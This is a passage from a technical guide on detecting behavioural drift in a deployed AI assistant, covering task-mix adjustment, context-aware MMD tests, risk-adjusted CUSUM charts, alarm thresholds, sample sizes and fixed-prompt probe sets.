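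Some task difficulty will always go unmeasured, so the last check is to work out how much of it there could be without changing the conclusion. A similar question arose in the debate over hospital mortality ratios. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied to Mohammed and colleagues on behalf of the unit that had developed the English ratios. They accepted that poor recording affects the ratios, but called the example of the two hospitals extreme and said that what mattered was the size of the effect. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites evidence that leaving out patients' other illnesses moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts. The disputed variable therefore made little difference to most trusts, but this doesn't show how much difference an unrecorded variable would have made.

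If a stratum contains an easy and a hard group whose flagged rates differ by $d$, and the hard group's share grows by $\Delta$, the stratum's flagged rate rises by $d \times \Delta$ with no change in behaviour. In the earlier example of the assistant, the flagged rate was 5% for everyday advice requests and 30% for requests from people in serious distress, a gap of 25 points. To produce the whole 3-point rise on advice, the distressed group would have to grow by 12 points, from 20% of advice requests to 32%.

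To check whether it did, people can read a sample of advice requests from each month without knowing which month each came from. Suppose they read 1,000 from each and find that 20% of the first month's requests and 22% of the second's are from people in distress. Allowing for chance, the true growth is unlikely to be more than about 5.6 points, which could explain at most 1.4 points of the 3-point rise. At least 1.6 points would then need another explanation, before allowing for chance in the flagged rates themselves. The same formula limits how much of the rise could come from some other difference between the months that the readers might have overlooked. If the flagged rates for easy and hard requests differed by 10 points, the hard group's share of advice requests would have to grow by 30 points to account for the rise, which would be hard to miss in a sample of that size.

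## Comparing behaviour when tasks have no clean categories

An analyst who reads a sample of advice requests can find that more of them come from people in distress, but only if someone thought to look for distress. Requests also differ by degrees in topic, length and difficulty, so any boundary between two categories will separate some requests that are nearly alike. An analyst can avoid drawing boundaries by comparing each current request with similar baseline requests.

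### Matching and reweighting

Suppose an analyst rates advice requests from 0 to 10 for how serious the user's situation is, and a judge model scores the replies from 0 to 100 for unfounded agreement. Four baseline requests have seriousness 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their replies score 10, 14, 22 and 38. The table pairs each of four current requests with the baseline request closest to it in seriousness.

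| Current request: seriousness, score | Closest baseline request: seriousness, score | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 17 | 2, 14 | +3 |
| 7, 37 | 8, 38 | −1 |
| 8, 41 | 8, 38 | +3 |
| 9, 45 | 8, 38 | +7 |
| Average score 35 | Average score 32 | +3 |

The average score rose from 21 to 35, but the matched pairs differ by only 3 points on average. The other 11 points come from the more serious requests in the current window. Two of the matches are inexact, but here their errors happen to cancel.

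*Matching* is a form of *reweighting*. The analyst gave one baseline request a weight of three, another a weight of one and the other two a weight of zero. A smoother method calculates a weight for every baseline request from its *propensity score* $e$, the probability that a request with its characteristics came from the current window. For windows of equal size, the weight is $e/(1-e)$.

In the third case, when the phone app launched and an edit made advice worse, the propensities were 40% for coding, 50% for writing and 75% for advice. The weights are therefore 2/3, 1 and 3. They turn the baseline mix of 60%, 30% and 10% into the current mix of 40%, 30% and 30%, and raise the baseline flagged rate from 2.5% to 4.3%. The current rate was 5.2%, so behaviour accounts for the remaining 0.9 points, as it did in the decomposition at current shares. A classifier like the one Cai and colleagues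 use can also estimate propensities from the full text of a request, without categories.

### Embeddings, kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

A rating for seriousness leaves out most of what a request contains. An embedding, the list of numbers that Clio also uses to find texts with similar meanings, keeps more of it. A *kernel* is a function that converts the distance between two items into a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

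$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. On the seriousness scale with $\sigma = 2$, requests one point apart have a similarity of 0.88, and requests six points apart have a similarity of 0.01.

A kernel can also compare two whole collections. Let $s^0_i$ be the score or embedding of a baseline reply and $s^1_i$ that of a current one. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

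$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s^0_i,s^0_j)+\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s^1_i,s^1_j)-\frac{2}{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(s^0_i,s^1_j)$$

The formula adds the average similarities within the two periods and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is large when replies from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other period. If each $s$ is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise, and the kernel multiplies the two values, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the flagged rates. With a Gaussian kernel on finer scores, MMD also detects changes that don't affect the average, such as scores becoming more extreme in both directions.

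MMD has the same weakness as the overall flagged rate. In the third case, the version based on flags gives 2.7 percentage points, the whole observed rise, because the formula does not account for the requests.

### Context-aware drift detection

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, adapted MMD to compare records from the two periods only when their contexts are similar. Each record has a statistic $S$, which the analyst monitors, and a context $C$, which may change freely. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that $S$ has the same distribution in both periods for every context that occurs in the current window. They released the method in the open-source library of Seldon, the machine-learning software company where they worked.

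Cobb and Van Looveren set three requirements for a detector. It should not react at all to changes that a shift in contexts explains, it should react to other changes, and it should be most sensitive in the contexts that are now most common.

The third requirement corresponds to what medical statisticians call the average effect of a treatment on the treated. They compare how patients who received a drug fared with how those same patients would have fared without it, ignoring people who would never have taken it. Here the treatment is arriving in the current window, so we compare the replies that current requests received with the replies they would have received under the baseline system. As in the medical case, this requires a strong assumption, that the context records everything about a request that both changed between the periods and affects the reply.

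The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside the contexts of a quarter of the current records.
2. For each of these contexts, $c$, give every remaining record a weight that is large if its own context is similar to $c$. A regression on the contexts supplies the weights, and lowers them where many similar records crowd together, so that a common kind of request doesn't count for more in this step just because it is common.
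3. Compute MMD with these weights. If $a_i$ are the weights of the baseline records and $b_i$ those of the current ones, the squared distance at $c$ is

$$\hat U(c)=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(s^0_i,s^0_j)+\sum_{i,j}b_ib_j\,k(s^1_i,s^1_j)-2\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,k(s^0_i,s^1_j)$$

4. Average $\hat U(c)$ over the contexts set aside in the first step. They come from the current window, so common current contexts have more influence on the average.

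Ordinary MMD is the special case in which every baseline record has weight $1/n_0$ and every current record has weight $1/n_1$. In the weighted version, a pair of replies matters only if both requests resemble $c$, and therefore each other.

### Why shuffling the labels fails

The analyst still has to check whether chance could have produced the result. An ordinary MMD test does this by randomly shuffling the labels "baseline" and "current" and recomputing the statistic, perhaps 100 times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a larger statistic than the real labels. A small p-value, usually below 5%, counts as evidence of a difference.

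Shuffling assumes that each record could equally well have carried either label, which is false when the task mix has changed. In the month of the app launch, advice made up 10% of the baseline and 30% of the current window. After a shuffle, it makes up about 20% of both. Shuffling therefore removes the difference in task mix, and the real statistic can look extreme for that reason alone.

Cobb and Van Looveren instead redraw each label using the estimated propensity score, a method the statistician Paul Rosenbaum published in 1984. An advice request has a 75% chance of being labelled "current", and a coding request has a 40% chance. Redrawing the labels keeps the difference in task mix between the periods but randomly shuffles similar requests between them. If the model's behaviour in a given context has not changed, the statistic computed with the real labels should look like those computed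 with redrawn labels.

This procedure lets the sizes of the two groups vary from one redraw to the next. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, keep both sizes fixed. They prove that the false alarm rate then stays at or below the chosen level for any amount of data, if the true propensities are known. An AI provider has to estimate the propensities, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

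### Tests on simulated data and images

Cobb and Van Looveren compared their detector with the ordinary MMD test and with a matched-subsample method, which randomly selects baseline records so that their contexts resemble the current ones, then applies that test. They first checked for false alarms by changing only the contexts. Without drift, the p-values from many runs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest gap between the observed distribution and an even one. With 100 runs, a sound test usually scores between about 0.05 and 0.15, and a test whose p-values are all close to zero scores 1.

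| Change in contexts, with no drift | Context-aware | Matched subsample | Ordinary MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Range of contexts narrows to a half | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Range of contexts narrows to an eighth | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Shares of two groups change | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.28 to 0.38 | – |
| Images from one predicted class instead of six | 0.08 | 0.89 | – |

When the contexts narrowed, ordinary MMD raised false alarms in almost every run, while the matched subsample did reasonably well. But the matched subsample's p-values were clearly uneven when the shares of the two groups changed, and it failed on images, where it had to estimate how contexts were distributed in six dimensions. The third requirement also mattered. When Cobb and Van Looveren averaged over the contexts of both periods instead of only the current one, the gap rose to between 0.37 and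 0.55 in one set of simulations.

They then added real drift and measured how well each method's p-values separated runs with drift from runs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one setup, the current contexts fell into two clusters, and they added drift of a quarter of a standard deviation in one of them. With 1,024 records, the context-aware detector scored 0.80 and the matched subsample 0.68. The subsample had the right mix, but its test still compared records across clusters, which added noise.

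The image test used ImageNet photographs in six broad classes. The context was a classifier's predicted class probabilities, and drift meant replacing the kinds of object within a class. The mix of classes stayed constant, which made the comparison with ordinary MMD fair. With 1,024 images, the context-aware detector scored 0.95 and ordinary MMD 0.65 when one class had drifted, and 1.00 and 0.88 when two had. With three or more drifted classes, the two methods scored almost equally. With only 128 images and one drifted class, both were little better than guessing.

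An edit that affects only advice resembles drift in a single class, where the context-aware detector had its largest advantage. But the edit in the third case raised the flagged rate on advice only from 10% to 13%, a tenth of a standard deviation for a yes-or-no flag. The smallest shift Cobb and Van Looveren simulated was twice as large, and their detector scored only 0.67 on it with 1,024 records. If a provider already has good task labels and a specific behaviour to check, comparing flagged rates within strata is simpler and may well be more sensitive.

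### Applying it to a language model

For an assistant, the context is an embedding of the request and the messages before it. It must not include the reply, for the same reason that task labels must not. The image test therefore can't be copied directly, because its context was the model's own output. The statistic can be a judge's score, which limits the test to one behaviour, or an embedding of the reply. An embedding can reveal changes nobody thought to score, but it will also detect harmless ones, such as a new style of heading.

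The closest published demonstration uses posts from 20 online newsgroups rather than data from an AI assistant. Seldon's *Context-aware drift detection on news articles* uses a topic classifier's probabilities as the context. It increases the posts about baseball and hockey by 50% and cuts those about two computer topics by 50%. Ordinary maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) consistently reported drift, while the context-aware detector's p-values stayed evenly spread, as expected when there is no drift beyond the change in topics.

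Such conditional tests are still rare in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitor the relation between inputs and outcomes, although many monitor inputs or predictions. Research that applies MMD to language models has mostly relied on repeating the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses MMD to check which model a provider is really serving. *DistDNA* (2026) computes it separately for each prompt and then averages the results, and *AgentProv* (2026) counts an AI agent's two tool choices as similar only if the prompt template was also the same. Repeating prompts makes matching unnecessary, but real users rarely send the same request twice.

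The closest recent tests on ordinary text come from work on *conditional independence*. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) uses the fact that a model's behaviour on a given request is unchanged if and only if the reply, once the request is known, carries no further information about the period. Any test of conditional independence can therefore serve as a drift test, after a small adjustment to the sample. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to German parliamentary speeches and a language model's summaries of them, to check whether a summary reveals the speaker's party or gender beyond what the speech itself reveals. A drift test would replace the speech with the request, the summary with the reply, and the party with the period.

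### When the embedding misses something

Simnacher and colleagues also measured how often the test raises false alarms when an embedding drops relevant information. They created an artificial yes-or-no label from one embedding of each speech, so the summary could add no further information about the label, and then ran the test with three other embeddings of the speech. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the test raised false alarms in 6% of runs with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. The rate rose because more data made the leftover difference easier to detect. Adding an embedding trained to predict the label reduced the rate at 10,000 speeches to 38%. When the test included the embedding that had produced the label, the rate was at most 12%.

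The harm from leaving out an embedding depends on the data. When Simnacher and colleagues built the yes-or-no label from a different embedding, leaving that one out did little harm. But if the embedding used for an assistant captures the topic of an advice request and misses the user's distress, a rise in the share of distressed users would look like drift.

The choice of test also matters. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) paired real texts from language model evaluations with simulated scores that depended only on recorded characteristics such as length. Some existing tests raised false alarms in up to 81% of runs at a nominal rate of 5%, compared with 4.8% to 6.0% for the paper's own test. Before relying on any of these methods, a provider can run a similar check by repeatedly drawing two samples from the baseline alone, one with longer requests than the other,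 and counting how often the test reports drift. Since the same system wrote all the replies, frequent alarms mean that the embedding or the test does not adjust properly for length.

Lee and colleagues proved that when the context is continuous, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5% in every possible situation without drift has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular drift. No two requests are exactly alike, so without further assumptions any difference between replies could come from a tiny difference between requests. A useful test has to assume that the system treats similar requests similarly, and the kernel determines which requests count as similar. Language models can violate this assumption, since rewording a question may change the answer. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) therefore tests whether replies differ by more than harmless rewording would produce.

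### Cost, gaps and causes

The regression behind the weights takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records and memory proportional to its square, as Moskvichev and colleagues point out for their own versions. Doubling the sample makes the regression take eight times as long, and a week of 10,000 interactions needs a table of 100 million similarities. Cobb and Van Looveren tested samples of up to 2,048. Lee and colleagues offer a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to the sample size, but it relies on good estimates of how much more common each kind of request has become.

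No version can compare requests that have no counterpart in the baseline. Overlap has to hold in only one direction, since baseline requests that no longer occur get little weight. However, the detector may report drift when a new kind of request appears. Seldon's demonstration adds film reviews to the news posts as an example of something the detector should flag. For an assistant, such an alarm would not show that behaviour had changed. As with any new kind of task, the analyst should first set these requests aside, identifying them here by a propensity close to 1, and report their share.

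A p-value also doesn't show what changed. The weights help somewhat by showing which baseline requests the detector matched with the current ones. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) goes further by identifying the contexts in which the two periods differ. An analyst could learn, for example, that behaviour had changed on long requests about family quarrels. The paper demonstrates this on process monitoring and dynamical systems, but not on text.

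In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose readable descriptions of what might have changed, then test those descriptions on new data. This was the fastest of the methods they compared when the real change was simple enough to put into words. But their null hypothesis is that the whole stream stays the same, so a change in the mix of tasks would also trigger the alarm. The description might show that the tasks had changed, for example if it read "more requests about relationships" rather than "replies take the user's side more often".

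## Setting an alarm that runs over time

The tests described so far compare two periods once. To notice drift early, a provider has to repeat them every day for every kind of task, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If it tests 20 kinds of task daily at the 5% level and nothing changes, it will get one false alarm a day on average. If the tests are independent, 64% of days will have at least one.

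The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. A stratum then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%. False alarms fall to one every 20 days, but the tests miss more real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of alarms that are false. It ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. The last p-value below its threshold raises an alarm, and so do all the smaller ones. If the four smallest are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, and the rest are larger, Bonferroni gives one alarm and Benjamini–Hochberg gives three. The extra alarms help when one bad edit affects several tasks. On a day without drift, however, every alarm is false, and the procedure still raises at least one on about 5% of such days.

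Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests over time. In *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall points out that repeated testing makes a false alarm certain eventually. He recommends judging an alarm instead by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before it sounds. This should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real change.

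### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms. He drew a batch of records from a census dataset on each of 30 simulated days and compared it with a fixed reference sample from the same data, so every alarm was false. One of the five detectors was the *population stability index* (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts records into bins and compares the share $p_i$ of baseline records in each bin with the current share $q_i$:

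$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The index is zero when the shares are equal. Singh used ten bins and the usual industry threshold of 0.2. The table compares the index with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with a classifier trained to tell reference records from new ones.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classifier |
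|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The PSI tends to give false alarms on small batches because its threshold ignores the sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 14 features to check, at least one is very likely to exceed the 0.2 threshold by chance in a batch of 50.

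Singh also simulated real drift by raising people's recorded ages, phasing the change in over ten days with 200 records a day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a 5-year rise after an average of 7.4 days and a 20-year rise after 2 days. The PSI took 5.2 and 2.6 days. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy, with its default kernel, never detected either rise.

The study is less useful on the Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in his full results are the same with and without it at every batch size. He also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. A single daily test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. That is several times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov count, so the software may already have applied a correction in both versions.

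All five detectors used only the incoming records, not what a model did with them, so for an assistant the PSI detects mix shift. When the phone app raised advice from 10% to 30% of the invented assistant's interactions, the PSI was 0.30. With three tasks and 10,000 interactions in each window, chance alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.0004, so the provider could set a threshold far below 0.2 if it wanted to catch smaller shifts.

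### Charts that accumulate evidence

Since the 1920s, factories have used *control charts* to watch for changes. A *Shewhart chart* plots each new measurement and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. The C1 rule from disease surveillance works in much the same way but uses a moving baseline. Because a Shewhart chart judges each point separately, it is quick to show a large jump but slow to show a small, lasting change.

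An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives recent measurements more weight:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1}$$

With a small $\lambda$ the chart draws on a long history, and with $\lambda = 1$ it becomes a Shewhart chart.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up how far measurements exceed the normal mean $\mu_0$, in standard deviations $\sigma$, after subtracting an allowance $k$:

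$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{x_t-\mu_0}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

It raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Small excesses add up, but the sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not delay a later alarm. Analysts usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum can detect decreases.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for the three charts, using $\lambda = 0.2$ for the EWMA and $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ for the CUSUM.

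| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With 3,000 writing interactions a week and a flagged rate of 3%, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. A lasting rise to 3.3% would take about 44 weeks to show on a Shewhart chart and about 10 on either of the other two charts. A rise in the flagged rate for advice from 10% to 13%, about three standard deviations, would show on all three within two or three weeks. The CUSUM would detect the slow rise in the writing rate that a rolling baseline missed for 20 weeks. Without chance variation, the CUSUM would cross its limit in week 7, when the flagged rate reached 3.7%.

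This depends on keeping $\mu_0$ fixed. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, note that machine-learning researchers use the same chart under the name "Page-Hinkley test", but usually set $\mu_0$ to the average of all observations so far, including the newest. An expanding baseline like this gradually moves with the drift.

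After an engineer reverses a faulty edit, the analyst can restart the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the mean is still one standard deviation too high, this *head start* shortens the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The run length between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

A changing mix of patients can distort a chart of surgical deaths, just as a changing mix of tasks can distort a chart of the overall flagged rate. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) addressed this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by scoring each outcome against the patient's expected risk.

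For the assistant, let $p_t$ be the baseline flagged rate for the task of interaction $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if reviewers flag the reply and 0 otherwise. The chart tests whether the *odds* of a flag, $p/(1-p)$, have risen by a factor $R$:

$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad W_t = y_t \ln R - \ln\bigl(1+(R-1)\,p_t\bigr)$$

The score $W_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed outcome's probability if the odds have risen and its probability if they haven't. With $R = 2$, the flagged rate on advice would rise from 10% to 18.2%. A flagged advice reply is then 1.82 times as likely if the odds have risen, so it scores $\log 1.82 = 0.60$. An unflagged one is 0.909 times as likely, so it scores −0.095.

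| Task | Expected rate | Rate if the odds double | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged | Average score without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 2.0% | +0.68 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Writing | 3% | 5.8% | +0.66 | −0.030 | −0.009 |
| Advice | 10% | 18.2% | +0.60 | −0.095 | −0.026 |

The last column shows why a change in the task mix alone does not push the chart towards an alarm. Advice replies are flagged more often than coding replies, but each unflagged one subtracts nearly ten times as much. As long as each task keeps its expected flag rate, the average score is negative for all three tasks, and therefore for any mix of them, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

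An unadjusted CUSUM assumes a rate of 2.5% for every interaction. After the app launch, when the overall rate is 4.3% with no change in behaviour, its average score is +0.005 per interaction. It would reach a limit of 4.5 after roughly 900 interactions, which is less than a day's worth.

Steiner and colleagues tested their chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They used the first two years of data to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, and a chart that didn't adjust for patient risk signalled in 1995 that they were doing unusually well. The adjusted chart gave no signal, because the trainees had received the easier cases. The unadjusted chart also signalled that one experienced surgeon's results had deteriorated, and that signal disappeared after adjustment too.

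With a limit of 4.5, they calculated that the chart would average about 9,600 patients between false alarms and take 215 patients to detect a doubling in the odds of death. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, set to the same false alarm rate, took 485 patients to detect the same change. They also ran a second chart to detect a halving of the odds. If performance improves and nobody updates the expected rates, the first chart becomes less sensitive to a later deterioration.

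### When the adjusted chart misleads

Even with the right expected rates, a mix shift changes how often false alarms occur. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, set a chart to average 7,500 patients between false alarms, then changed only the patient mix. A much riskier mix reduced the average to 4,342, and a low-risk one raised it to 12,434. Differences between actual years at the British centre were no more than about 10%. A provider should therefore recalculate its alarm limit after a large mix shift, such as the app launch. Wittenberg also recalculated Steiner and colleagues' 9,600 with a finer approximation and got 7,388.

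A single chart for all tasks can also miss a change in one of them. If the odds of a flag double on advice alone, the average score for advice becomes +0.031. But at the baseline mix, advice is only a tenth of the interactions, and the negative scores from coding and writing bring the overall average to −0.001. The provider therefore also needs a separate chart for each task.

The choice of $R$ also affects how quickly the chart detects a small rise. A chart for doubled odds ($R = 2$) has a positive average score on advice only if the flagged rate exceeds 13.75%, so it could take a long time to detect a rise to 13%. With $R = 1.35$, the average score at 13% is slightly positive. Franck and colleagues' chart extends the method to changes that affect high-risk and low-risk cases differently. It takes its expected rates from a machine-learning model's predictions, so it could use a separate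 prediction for each request.

Wrong expected rates are the most serious problem. If requests under the same label become harder, for example because more advice requests come from people in distress, the chart will eventually signal. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths that led to each signal, since the risk formula leaves out factors such as lung disease. They add that surgeons might make themselves look better than predicted if they could adjust the risk scores by their own judgement. The equivalent for an assistant is to have people who didn't make the recent changes read the flagged replies and the requests that prompted them.

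### Setting the limit

Heart surgeons at the British centre operated on about 1,000 patients a year, so a run length of 7,388 meant a false alarm about every seven years. The invented assistant's provider scores that many interactions in about five days, so it needs a higher limit.

Betting theory gives a simple way to choose the alarm threshold. Zhou and colleagues treat monitoring as a game in which a gambler bets that the data have changed. On the risk-adjusted chart, each flagged advice reply multiplies the gambler's money by 1.82 and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.909. If the true flag rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and large winnings are evidence of change. An alarm that sounds when the winnings reach $1/\alpha$ has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, however often the analyst checks the chart.

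For this chart, a limit of $h$ corresponds to winnings of $e^h$, so the guarantee holds for any task mix if the expected rates are right. The guarantee is very cautious. A limit of 4.5 guarantees an average of only 90 interactions between false alarms, but the real average for heart surgery was in the thousands. Raising the limit to make up for this adds little delay, because the guaranteed run length grows exponentially with $h$ while the delay grows only in proportion to it. A limit of 11.5 on the advice chart guarantees an average of about 100,000 advice interactions between false alarms, or nearly two years. If the odds doubled, the chart would reach that limit after about 375 advice interactions, in less than three days. Twenty such charts, each with 1,000 interactions a week, would produce at most one false alarm every five weeks on average.

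In practice, the expected rates are estimates. Zhou and colleagues replace the unknown average with one from a calibration sample and prove that the guarantee holds approximately as the sample grows. As few as 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments.

A provider can also measure the run length by replaying stored baseline interactions through the chart. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM charts to text as a model writes it, resets the chart after each alarm and divides the amount of error-free text by the number of alarms. The replay should use the provider's own system. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A second rule, based on another measure, detected more of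 the declines but raised alarms in 6 of the 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of the 12 with Gemma.

*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' risks, compares three alarm limits and recommends none of them as a default. It advises fixing an acceptable false alarm rate in advance and recalibrating when the population changes. The strictest limit produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but it would have let a faulty model score patients for longer before anyone noticed. Average detection delays can also make a strict limit look better than it is, because they leave out runs in which the alarm missed the drift.

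### How many interactions a test needs

No limit can make up for too little data. To detect a change from rate $r_0$ to $r_1$ between two windows of equal size, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of success (80% *power*), each window needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)\bigr]}{(r_1-r_0)^2}$$

interactions. For a rise on advice from 10% to 13%, this is about 1,770. With the 1,000 advice interactions that the provider scores in an ordinary week, a comparison of two weeks would detect the rise only 56% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 20 strata raises the requirement to about 3,370, and detecting half the rise would take about 6,700 without the correction.

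Advice is 10% of the traffic, so getting 1,770 advice interactions requires a random sample of about 17,700. It is cheaper to label a large sample by task first and then have the judge model score extra advice interactions. This oversampling does not bias the rate for advice if the advice interactions are chosen at random. To compute the overall rate, the analyst must weight each task by its true share of traffic, because a plain average of the scored interactions would make the assistant look much worse than it is.

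These numbers assume independent interactions, but those from the same user tend to resemble each other. If every user contributes $m$ interactions and the correlation between two outcomes from the same user is $\rho$, the required sample grows by the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho$$

With five interactions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so 1,770 becomes about 2,480. With a correlation of only 0.05, forty interactions from one person carry as much information as about 14 from different people.

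Clustering also causes false alarms. Eight flagged advice replies in a row to one user add 4.8 to the risk-adjusted chart, which is enough to cross a limit of 4.5. Woodall warns that variation beyond what a chart's model expects can greatly increase false alarms, and says the best way to adjust for it is unresolved. The simplest precaution is to score one randomly chosen interaction per user in each window. An analyst who wants to score more interactions can set the limit by replaying baseline data with each user's interactions kept together and in order.

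### A real change may be too small to matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes detectable. If a provider scored a million advice interactions in each window, a rise in the share of flagged replies from 10% to 10.1% would usually be statistically significant at the 5% level, though it adds only one flagged reply per thousand. The provider should decide beforehand the smallest change that would justify action, and then compare the plausible range of the actual change with that threshold.

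Suppose the minimum rise for advice is 2 percentage points. If the observed rate rises from 10% to 13% between two windows of 1,770 advice interactions each, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.9 to 5.1 points. The rise is probably real, but it may be smaller than 2 points. Showing with 80% power that a true 3-point rise exceeds the minimum would take about 16,000 advice interactions per window. An engineer doesn't need that much evidence to start looking into the cause. The minimum should be much lower for rare but dangerous replies.

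### Reading three alarms together

A provider can run an overall alarm on the plain flagged rate, a risk-adjusted chart for each task, and a mix alarm, such as the PSI, on the task shares. The combination of alarms that go off suggests what to do next. Before acting on a per-task alarm, the analyst should check that the judge and the task labeller have not changed.

| Overall | Per task | Mix | Likely explanation | Action |
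|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No change large enough to detect | Continue, and check that each task has enough scored interactions to reveal a change that matters |
| No | No | Yes | New task shares with little effect on the overall rate | Recalculate the alarm limits and look for new kinds of task |
| No | Yes | No | Drift in a small task, or opposite changes that cancel out | Read requests and replies from that task, then test with fixed prompts |
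| No | Yes | Yes | A mix shift that hides drift, as when a large firm signed up during a bad edit | Investigate the task as above, and report the standardised rate |
| Yes | No | No | Small changes in the same direction on several tasks, or chance | Check a risk-adjusted chart of all tasks together and score more interactions |
| Yes | No | Yes | A mix shift alone, as after the app launch | Confirm with the standardised rate, don't look for an edit to reverse, and consider whether the growing task needs improvement |
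| Yes | Yes | No | Drift, or harder requests under the same label | Compare the requests, look for recent changes to the system, and test with fixed prompts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both a mix shift and drift, as when the app launch coincided with the warmer system prompt | Split the change into its two effects, then investigate the tasks that raised alarms |

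## Checking an alarm with fixed prompts

An alarm on advice may mean that the system now behaves differently, or that people are asking for harder advice. An analyst can test the first explanation with a *probe set*, a fixed set of prompts sent to the system repeatedly. Because the prompts stay the same, the mix of tasks can't change between runs, and the requests within a task can't get harder.

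### Test questions, replay and running two versions side by side

The simplest probe set is a list of test questions that an analyst writes. It contains no private data, and outsiders can send it to a commercial model without the provider's help. But it resembles users' real work only as far as the analyst guessed that work correctly.

A provider can instead *replay* stored user requests, which keep the wording and difficulty of real use. It should replay a conversation only up to one chosen request and score the next reply, because the user's later messages respond to the old system's answers. Replaying a coding request also requires the files as they were at the time. The system's tools should run in a sandbox, a closed copy of their environment, so that replaying a request can't send the same email twice.

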